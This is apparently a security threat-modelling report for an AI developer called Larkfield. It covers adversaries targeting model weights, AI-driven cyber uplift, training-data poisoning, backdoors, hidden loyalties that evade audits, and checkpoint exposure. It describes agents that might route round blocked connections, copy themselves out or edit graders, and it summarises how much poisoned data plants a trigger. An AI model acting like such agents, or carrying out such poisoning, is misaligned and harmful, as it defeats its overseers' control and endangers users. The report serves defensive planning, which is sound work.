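Studying the weights yields less, because beyond the architecture a thief can learn little from them about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could question it about them. A reader replied that frontier models probably were not trained on such documents. Either way, those who gain from studying the weights are rival developers and states with their own AI programmes.

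Removing a stolen model's safeguards would help anyone whose purposes the developer forbids. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development, so the beneficiaries range from security services to terrorist groups. RAND places the best-resourced terrorist groups at OC3. Continuing the model's training at full scale requires a large cluster, so only states and big companies could do it. They would prefer to steal one of Larkfield's 14 TB training checkpoints rather than the 2 TB of finished weights.

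A thief may also want to sell or publish the weights rather than use the model. Banerjee thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, although cheap open models make that price doubtful. That would be a hundred times the largest OC3 budget and enough to motivate a criminal group. Activists might publish the weights on principle. A state probably would not, because the developer could recognise its own model, for example by using a secret phrase it had trained the model to answer, and exposure would harm the state diplomatically.

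Adversaries have different motives for altering a model. They do it to hold a rival back or to reach the rival's customers, which suits a state or a competitor better than a gang that wants to be paid. Larkfield uses motive to match adversaries with assets, but it doesn't exclude anyone for lack of a motive, because a buyer can appear suddenly and Larkfield would not hear about it.

### Insiders

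RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap and a disgruntled researcher lacks a syndicate's million-dollar budget and team of ten. This grouping is sensible for planning a budget but less helpful for listing attack paths, because an insider already has access that a syndicate must first gain.

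TARA distinguishes the external adversary, the insider and the trusted insider. Larkfield defines them by what a person's account can do. An insider has an ordinary account, which can start training jobs and read internal documents. A trusted insider can change the rules, for instance by granting permissions, reconfiguring the gateway or approving a release.

These categories don't cover why someone turns against the company. RAND notes that an adversary may bribe or blackmail an employee, or place its own candidate in a job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction, approaches to former employees and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. Their experts worried about such methods most, but they were thinking of research ideas, which can be passed on in conversation. 2 TB of weights can't be, so an adversary seeking them would want to recruit someone whose account can read a checkpoint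 or open a way out of the network.

Some of those people do not work for Larkfield. Contractors maintain parts of the cluster, and the cloud provider's administrators control the machines in both serving regions. Larkfield can vet the contractors and restrict their accounts, but it can do neither with the administrators. It lists the administrators as trusted insiders at another company and relies on assumption A1, that they cannot read the memory of its serving machines. If A1 is false, they are as dangerous as Larkfield's own administrators, and Larkfield knows much less about them.

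One person, such as an engineer with access to the checkpoint store, can fall under several levels. If she is angry and acts alone, she counts as OC3, although her money and time would put an outsider at OC1 or OC2. If a foreign service recruits her, the operation is OC4, because she supplies the access and the service supplies the tools, the destination for the files and the legal cover. If she leaves and tries again after Larkfield has closed her accounts, she has one person's resources and remembers the network well. If she only types her password into a fake login page, she isn't an adversary, and the level depends on whoever set up the page.

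Larkfield therefore records each adversary as a combination of starting access and backing. A single entry, "employee, OC3", would not cover an employee backed by a state.

### AI and the supply of skill

RAND's levels classify an operation by its people, time and money. AI models can now do some of the work those people do. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's findings from December 2025. Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. One model had completed an expert-level task for the first time, and the length of tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

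AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do but keeps the results comparable.

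In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a separate firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the models completed nearly all of them.

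AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Its earlier ranges were small and undefended. On 1 December 2026 it published results from a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

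An OC1 budget would pay for five such runs, but that does not give every amateur the capability of a criminal syndicate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran without their safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The models also only had to recover the hash of an administrator's password, a much narrower goal than getting 2 TB past a monitored gateway. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the results did not show a model could evade a capable security team.

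Safeguards are the least durable of these reassurances, because anyone who holds an open-weight model can remove them. AISI thinks open-weight models may gain comparable skills in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

### What this does to a score

RAND's definitions still apply despite the change, because they describe what an operation is comparable to. An amateur whose software does the work of ten professionals is running an operation with OC3 skills, regardless of its cost. The change has a larger effect on how many people can run such an operation.

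Suppose five criminal groups each try once a year to take over an administrator's account at Larkfield, with a 1 per cent chance of success, and 200 lone hackers each try once a year with a 0.01 per cent chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 7 per cent. Now suppose AI raises each lone hacker's chance to 0.1 per cent and changes nothing else. The total rises to about 22 per cent, although each lone hacker still almost always fails. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, since hackers who use the same model would tend to succeed or fail together. But a team that scored only the most capable adversary on a path could miss this kind of increase.

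The change affects likelihood, not impact, and it affects some paths much more than others. A model can supply programming skill and sustained effort, but not an employee's badge, legal cover or access that a state has taken decades to build. Larkfield therefore reviews the paths it had reserved for OC3 and above because they need technical skill, but does not change those that need a recruited employee or a tapped cable.

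Scores also go out of date faster than most companies review them. AISI earlier estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles every eight months, which means it grows 2.8-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. RAND's levels date from 2024, so Larkfield keeps the definitions but judges for itself who can reach each level.

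### The developer's own agents

An AI agent on Larkfield's cluster could also take an action that nobody authorised, and specialists disagree about what kind of threat that is. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat", because such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out. Banerjee also counts the model among the possible thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, a software fault, a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show someone material they have no right to see. In the other, an outsider might use a model as a tool by poisoning its training data so that it collects secrets and sends them out when triggered.

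The choice of category matters because each suggests different countermeasures. Treating an agent as an insider sensibly leads a team to limit its permissions and log what it does, but an agent has no references to check or career to lose. Requiring two approvals also doesn't help if both approvers are copies of the same model, which is why Larkfield's second invariant requires two named people. Treating the agent as faulty software leads to testing and rollback. These are enough for accidental leaks, but an agent trying to finish its task might look for a way round a blocked connection, which an ordinary software fault would not do. Treating it as an outsider's tool focuses attention on the documents and web pages it reads, but misses an agent that goes wrong without outside influence.

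Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states substantially overlap with defences against misaligned models, although their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. The defences do overlap where data leaves the network, because a cap on outgoing traffic works regardless of the sender. The overlap is weaker inside the network, where an agent has legitimate work to do.

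Larkfield does not need to settle the dispute. It enters each agent account once, with the assets the account can reach, and lists all three causes beneath it. The reachable assets are the same whatever the cause, so the team traces the paths once. It estimates likelihood separately for each cause, because a prompt hidden in a web page and a badly trained model are not equally common.

### Larkfield's choice

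| Adversary | Starting access | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers, with or without AI (OC1 and OC2) | None | Included |
| Criminal groups and industrial spies (OC3) | None | Included |
| Employees and contractors acting alone (OC3) | Insider or trusted insider | Included |
| Foreign intelligence services, standard operations (OC4) | None, or a recruited or planted employee | Included |
| The cloud provider's administrators | Trusted insider at another company | Included, subject to A1 |
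| Larkfield's AI agents | Each agent's own account | Included, with three causes |
| Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Any | Left out |
| Larkfield's own government, using its legal powers | Whatever the law allows | Left out |

Larkfield includes OC4 because such operations are numerous and its weights are an obvious target. It leaves out OC5 because it could not currently stop an OC5 operation. It records that reason and does not claim that an OC5 attack is unlikely, because it has no evidence for that claim. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make protection against OC5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The team keeps a separate, unscored list of paths that only an OC5 adversary could follow, so that it can find them again.

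Larkfield leaves out its own government because a company can do little against a lawful order. RAND's analysis likewise mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that protection will be significantly harder for companies in countries where the intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

The security lead recommends these exclusions, and the chief executive signs for them. Excluding an adversary means accepting a loss, some of which would fall on people outside the company, and a security lead should not have to accept that alone. In the draft SL5 standard, the chief security officer or a site security manager accredits secure facilities, which makes sense because accreditation checks whether a building meets a specification.

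The signature expires after three months. A task length that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a little over half in that time. The signature expires sooner if an open-weight model solves a range as hard as Zero Energy, or if Larkfield's own model begins to speed up its research noticeably, which is when Thiergart and colleagues would expect the most capable states to take an interest.

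## Attack paths to training data and the training process

Larkfield's training process uses text and software from many people the company has never met. Anyone who contributes either has some influence over the final weights, so several attack paths begin outside Larkfield's network.

A crawler collects web pages, and a filtering program discards duplicates, spam and badly written text. Pre-training, the long first stage, teaches the model to predict the remaining text, about 20 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then trains it on 100,000 example conversations, half of them written by a contracting firm. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

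| Stage | Who can write to it | What an attacker could change | Possible loss | Where Larkfield might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page that the crawler visits | The text that arrives | A hidden behaviour in the model | Source records, such as a burst of similar pages |
| Filtering | The data team | The rules that decide what to discard | Poisoned text gets through | Planted bad samples that the filter should have caught |
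| Pre-training | Researchers, AI agents and the suppliers of software packages | The mix of data or the training code | A weaker model or a hidden behaviour | Code review, or a jump in training error |
| Fine-tuning | Contractors, the data team and customers who rate replies | Example conversations | The model obeys forbidden requests that contain a trigger | Review of individual examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers and AI agents | Tasks or grading code | The model learns whatever the altered grader rewards | Rescoring attempts with a clean copy of the grader |

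Job titles are a poor guide to the second column. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a machine-learning project among eight roles, with a data engineer in charge of the pipelines and a data scientist in charge of the model. At Larkfield, one researcher, or an AI agent working for her, may edit both the data mix and the grader on the same day, so the team fills in the column from the nightly export of permissions.

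### How much poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier assumption among researchers that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would protect large models because they train on more text. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

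Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens.

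The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to teach this behavior.

If 250 documents were also enough for Larkfield's model, the poison would be about one token in 48 million, and no spot check would find it. But Larkfield's model is 77 times larger than the largest in the study, and gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. They found that further clean training slowly weakened another backdoor, one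 that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into a command-line agent with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The 4-billion-parameter agent did this on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string planted in text the agent read. The backdoor almost never activated on clean prompts, and the agents' scores on ordinary tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

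These rates somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted one bad try as a success. The attack also took far more poison, 0.1 per cent of the corpus or about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. In a run with 20 times as much poison, it worked on only 0.8 per cent, so neither number is precise.

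The amount needed therefore seems to depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Lamerton and Roger (2026) saw a similar gap in fine-tuning in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their model learned to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence after fewer than 900 examples, but they used about 60,000 conversations to give it a hidden loyalty to a politician. Larkfield should treat the figure of 250 as evidence about simple triggers, not as a general threshold.

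It is still unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the resulting bias, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning draws on a model's everyday opinions but never activates a hidden trigger. Neither team tested models with more than 4 billion parameters.

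Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning either. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a planted persona appeared most often at intermediate shares of poison, and hardly at all when poison made up 60 per cent or more of the data. Dilution strengthened the effect only when the clean data was of the same kind as the poison; with general instruction data, the model almost never showed the persona. Cruder sabotage does more damage as the corrupted share of the data grows, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the resulting decline in general quality.

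### From a web page to the training set

An attacker who publishes a document cannot make Larkfield train on it. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on someone else's website would enter a training set, using simulated comments to avoid disturbing real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages. Software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set, which automated tools could do.

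The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look easier than it is, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a model to rewrite scraped text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

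Some datasets are easier to attack because they list web addresses instead of storing the content, and an attacker can buy addresses whose owners have let them lapse. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, an image dataset. That would be about 40,000 entries.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The account they cite is partly by Pliny, so Larkfield records it as a claim worth checking.

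### Contractors, graders and software packages

Fewer people write fine-tuning data than pretraining data, but each of them has more influence. Banerjee and Aarne think that an attacker needs inside access to reach most fine-tuning data, and they suspect that developers vet it less strictly than scraped text. But Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could infiltrate contractors, who write half of Larkfield's examples and whom Larkfield has never interviewed. One writer could produce a few hundred conversations with modest effort. Customers also have a little influence if Larkfield trains on their ratings, since a coordinated group could rate bad replies highly.

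Altering the grading code takes less effort than writing poisoned examples, because one edit affects every attempt the program scores. Suppose Larkfield's grader runs the model's code and awards a point if the code works. An insider could edit the grader to award slightly more for code with a particular weakness. The model would learn to write code with that weakness, and an audit of the training documents would find nothing, because the weakness appears in none of them. A second reviewer might catch the edit. None of the poisoning experiments described here altered a grader, so Larkfield has no measurement of how long such a change would have to stay in place to work. Honest mistakes in graders also teach models bad habits, so a saboteur could claim the edit was a mistake.

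A training job also loads software packages written by outsiders, and their code runs with the job's permissions. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories. The packages behind the most severe vulnerabilities included OpenSSL and Pillow, which many kinds of software use to handle encryption and images, so Larkfield cannot limit its checks to AI tools. The findings need some caution because the team used a language model to extract threats from articles and describes GPT-2, a transformer, as a convolutional network. Known flaws also show only where an attacker could get in.

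The malicious extension that Cursor reported after the Fireworks breach is closer to what Larkfield fears, because it would have reached users under a name they trusted.

### Theft of the data

Anyone who can read training data can usually copy it. For scraped text this hardly matters, because a rival could collect the same pages without breaking in. Larkfield's 20 trillion tokens would also be awkward to move, since they come to 80 TB at roughly four bytes per token.

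The valuable data is much smaller. If each of the 100,000 fine-tuning conversations has 1,000 tokens, the whole set is about 400 megabytes, and a thief could copy it out in minutes without triggering an alarm designed to detect theft of the weights. The thief would save the cost of the contractors and learn how Larkfield shapes its model. Theft of the filtering rules or graders would be more dangerous, because an attacker could test poisoned data against them before trying to insert it.

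### Protecting and auditing the process

To secure infrastructure, Banerjee and Aarne propose storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for changes to data or filters, logs of every transformation, and regular hash checks. They propose auditing data by filtering out poisoned data, looking for hidden signals in harmless-looking text, and tracing behaviours back to the examples that caused them. They also propose auditing the model's replies and internal workings, ideally at every checkpoint, and recommend monitoring the model after deployment in case these defences fail.

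They are pessimistic about filters. In their example, a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison, and the attacker still needs only 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the total. They assume 1,150 tokens per document. With Souly and colleagues' figure of 1,680, the attacker would need 420 million. Either way, the filter achieves more than the small percentage suggests, because the attacker needs a thousand times as many documents as without it. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, the attacker would have to comment on about 190 million pages instead of 190,000.

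An attacker who can test documents against a developer's training-data filter will submit only those that pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the work on them between teams, though they admit that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge in a few people. They also describe Phantom Transfer, a technique that produces poisoned examples that a language model fails to recognise even when told exactly how the attack works.

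### What tamper-evident records prove

Larkfield can keep tamper-evident records for its data and checkpoints, which nobody can change without leaving a trace. However, people tend to conclude more from each record than it supports.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a dataset | The file has not changed since Larkfield took the hash | Whether the text was clean when it arrived |
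| Address and time of collection | Where the crawler found a document | Who wrote it, and why |
| Signed checkpoint | Someone with the signing key approved this exact file | Whether that person was honest, or the training sound |
| Log of training batches | What the training program reported using | Whether the run used anything else |

All of this assumes that an intruder cannot also change the records. For checkpoint hashes, this is assumption A3. Hashes work best against an attacker who swaps the approved weights for a poisoned version trained elsewhere.

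To prove that a checkpoint came from the recorded data and nothing else, Larkfield would have to repeat the training and get an identical checkpoint, but large training runs are rarely exactly repeatable. Saving a checkpoint at every step would help an investigator, but if the run took 500,000 steps, checkpoints of 14 TB each would fill 7 million TB. Larkfield could instead make short stretches of the training repeatable and rerun a random selection of them.

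Records of the training data are most useful once somebody has found a bad behaviour in the model. The team can then search for the documents that might have caused it and go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them.

### Whether an audit can find a hidden loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty serves a particular person or organisation, its principal, while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger built three such models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each encouraged users to take extreme action if they already held extreme views that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable test conversations and almost never in others.

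The researchers then audited the models using only their replies. They tried five techniques, such as direct questioning and writing the start of an answer for the model to complete. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when they also knew what triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best result for any technique on any model was 17 per cent. Without the name, Petri, an automated auditing tool, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones.

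These results count against audits by conversation, but they have limits. Each test used 30 replies, and finding nothing in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent. The loyalty was also so narrow that it often failed to appear even when auditors knew everything about it. This narrowness made the loyalty hard to find, but would also have limited its use to an attacker.

Unlike these auditors, Larkfield has the weights and the training data. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which researchers detected backdoors from a model's internal activity, and Banerjee and Aarne also expect more from such methods than from questioning. It is unclear whether these methods still work on a model whose maker trained it to resist them. *AuditBench* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Its researchers found that models with planted behaviours often disclosed them when asked, and had to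 train the models further to conceal them, as a competent attacker would.

Checking the training data may reveal the loyalty sooner. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training mixtures and had a language model rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the conversations in the mixture were poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, and sampling works less well as poisoned conversations get rarer. If 250 of Larkfield's 100,000 fine-tuning conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have a 22 per cent chance of including even one. The set is small enough for a model to read in full, and Larkfield should have one do so.

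An auditor could also test every pairing from a list of possible principals and triggers. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, but testing 100 principals with 100 triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations, which a frontier developer could probably afford. The difficulty is making sure the list includes the right pair. Audits are therefore better at confirming a specific suspicion than at clearing a model, and Larkfield should not record a clean audit as proof that no loyalty exists.

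### Alteration without a specification

The lack of a functional specification is a bigger problem for training than for anything else in this analysis, because training is supposed to change the weights and nobody can say what the correct change would have been.

Even defining an alteration is hard. Someone who writes that Boeing is better than Airbus may be spreading propaganda or may be a pilot giving an honest opinion, and the text could be identical. Hu and colleagues could compare poisoned models with clean ones because they trained unpoisoned versions of their small models and knew the trigger. To make the same comparison, Larkfield would have to pay for a second full training run on data it knew to be clean, and even two clean runs would differ from each other.

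Larkfield can instead define an alteration as any data, code or setting that entered training without the required approval. It can check for this, and the definition covers both an insider who edits a grader and an intruder who changes a stored file. It does not cover poisoned web pages or a dishonest contractor's examples, because Larkfield collects or accepts those through its normal process. For those, the team has to test for particular model behaviours it fears, such as running a stranger's script, though an attacker may have chosen a different one.

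### Four candidate paths

The team enters four attack paths in its risk register but has not yet judged how likely they are. To use a path, an attacker needs every prerequisite listed for it.

| Path | Adversary | Prerequisites | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1. Poisoned public documents | Any outsider, from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service | The crawler collects the text; enough of it passes the filters; the behaviour survives later training; the trigger appears in use | Customers receive a model with a backdoor |
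| P2. Poisoned contractor examples | A dishonest contractor, or an outsider who recruits one or steals an account | The attacker can submit examples; reviewers accept enough of them; later training does not remove the behaviour; someone can send the trigger | The model obeys requests that it should refuse |
| P3. Altered grading code | An employee, an AI agent, or an outsider with a researcher's account | The account can edit the grader; review fails or does not happen; the change lasts long enough to affect training; release tests miss the result | The model learns a harmful habit, such as writing weak code |
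| P4. Malicious software package | A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service | A training job installs the package; the job's account can read the fine-tuning data or graders; the data can leave through the gateway or round it | A thief obtains the fine-tuning data and grading code |

P1 is compatible with the existing assumption A4, that outsiders can add to the scraped data. For P2, the team adds assumption A6 to the register: contractors can submit examples but cannot approve them. The head of fine-tuning owns this entry, and A6 would be false if any contractor account had approval rights.

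P3 has three entries for AI agents, one for each cause Larkfield distinguishes. An agent that edits a grader to make its own task easier could do the same harm as one following an attacker's instructions. P4 depends partly on A2, that all traffic leaves through one logged gateway, but a log may not help much when the stolen files are this small. The same package could also alter training data, or read checkpoints if the job's account has access to the store.

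## Attack paths to stored checkpoints

A thief needs only one copy of Larkfield's weights and will take whichever is easiest to reach. Larkfield's diagram shows every checkpoint in one store and the finished weights in two serving regions, but the team finds several other copies when it searches its machines and contracts.

### Counting copies and readers

| Place | What it holds | Who can read a whole copy |
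|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint store | 200 training checkpoints and the finished weights | 12 engineers and administrators |
| Cluster storage | The current run's latest checkpoints, and copies that researchers loaded for experiments | 70 researchers and 8 administrators |
| Evaluation machines in the cluster | The finished weights, and a compressed version of 0.5 TB | 15 testers |
| Backup site | The finished weights and one recent training checkpoint | 5 administrators |
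| Outside testing company | The finished weights | 9 of that company's employees |
| Serving regions | The finished weights | 6 engineers, and the cloud provider's administrators if A1 is false |

Some people appear in more than one row. Excluding the cloud provider, 96 people can read a complete copy, although the store's access list names only 12. Eleven programs, including the backup software, can also read one, and their passwords are stored in configuration files.

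Most of the copies have a purpose, but some are leftovers, such as a checkpoint that a researcher loads for a two-day experiment and forgets to delete. RAND gives leftover training checkpoints as an example of copies that nobody knows exist. Its experts also worried about emergency "break glass" accounts, which can give someone in operations or the legal department every encryption key.

The team counts copies and readers first because each one is a separate branch of the attack tree. Stronger security at the store does not protect a copy at the testing company. The count is also one of the few inputs that Larkfield can measure rather than guess.

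In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, illustrates how the risk of a leak depends on the number of people who can read the weights. He imagines a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is almost two-thirds likely. The 98 per cent is a guess with no stated time period, and the calculation treats the employees as independent. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be only about 5 per cent.

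The estimated risk therefore depends on the chance guessed for each person, but when that chance is small, the total grows almost in proportion to the number of people who can read the checkpoints. If the chance is one in 1,000 per person per year, the total is 1.2 per cent for the 12 people on the store's list and 9.2 per cent for the 96 who can actually read the checkpoints. A team that checked only the store's list would underestimate the risk nearly eightfold.

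RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. To get around this disagreement, RAND suggests letting people use the weights through software that runs the model without releasing the file. Most of Larkfield's 70 researchers probably need only this kind of access.

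### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND drew its candidate attack vectors from published work and its experts, then applied the tests of evidence described earlier. It consulted ATT&CK and ATLAS but made its own categories, partly so that readers outside the security industry could follow them. Only two of its 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats, although the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

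| Category | Attack vector | Precedent that RAND gives |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws that already have a fix | The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in an employee's media software, over two years after the fix |
| | Known flaws without a complete fix | Attackers on the UK electoral register used a Microsoft flaw that took months to fix |
| | Single zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) | Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four |
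| | Zero-days in bulk | Chinese law makes finders report flaws to the state before they tell the maker |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering (tricking people) | An intruder entered Uber in 2022 with targeted fake messages |
| | Guessing passwords | A self-spreading program guessed its way through Sony in 2014 |
| | Finding exposed credentials | Toyota left a key in public code |
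| | Expanding illegitimate access | Intruders at the Sands casino company went from a test server to a senior engineer's login |
| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication | Attackers forged a Microsoft signature by exploiting an old hash function |
| | Deliberate weaknesses | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened its cipher machines |
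| | Flaws in access control code | The book The Cuckoo's Egg recounts an early case |
| | Stolen secrets behind a protocol | Intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites, issued false certificates in 2011 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Wrong settings | Microsoft accidentally published 38 TB of confidential data in 2023 |
| | Less secure copies | Attackers took Uber's user data from backups outside its main systems |
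| | Less secure ways to log in | Attackers entered Citrix through an older email login |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | The LeftoverLocals flaw let one program read another's GPU memory |
| | Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | Someone planted a malicious component in a pre-release of PyTorch |
| | Prompts that make a model run code | A user of MathGPT reached its private settings |
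| | Extracting weights through queries | Researchers recovered one layer of several OpenAI models |
| | Imitating a model from its outputs | Researchers closely copied models using queries alone |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching disconnected networks | The security firm ESET counted 17 families of malware that crossed on USB devices |
| | Side channels (sound, power use and other leaks) | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine from the office below |
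| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | By 1947 the Soviet Union could listen to conversations up to 1,600 feet away |
| Unauthorised physical access | Direct access to machines | False janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| | Planted portable devices | A USB stick found in a car park infected US military networks in 2008 |
| | Devices away from the office | Chinese officials reportedly copied a US commerce secretary's laptop in 2007 |
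| | Defeating locks and cameras | Activists took over hundreds of thousands of Verkada cameras |
| | Breaking hardware protection | RAND gives techniques, such as freezing memory chips, but no incident |
| | Armed break-in | Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers |
| | Military takeover | Soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | Attackers reached 18,000 organisations through SolarWinds, a software supplier |
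| | Outside code in the codebase | A package that stole Bitcoin keys reached 8 million downloads |
| | Vendors with access to information | Attackers entered the US government's personnel office with a subcontractor's login |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for over a decade |
| | Extortion | Ukraine's officers reportedly faced Russian threats to kill their families |
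| | Placing a candidate in a job | The deputy head of an Israeli biological institute passed research to the Soviet Union |
| | Leverage over the organisation | US prosecutors accused Huawei of using ordinary business to steal secrets |
| | Access approved by the organisation | The FBI monitored internet use with its Carnivore tool under court orders |

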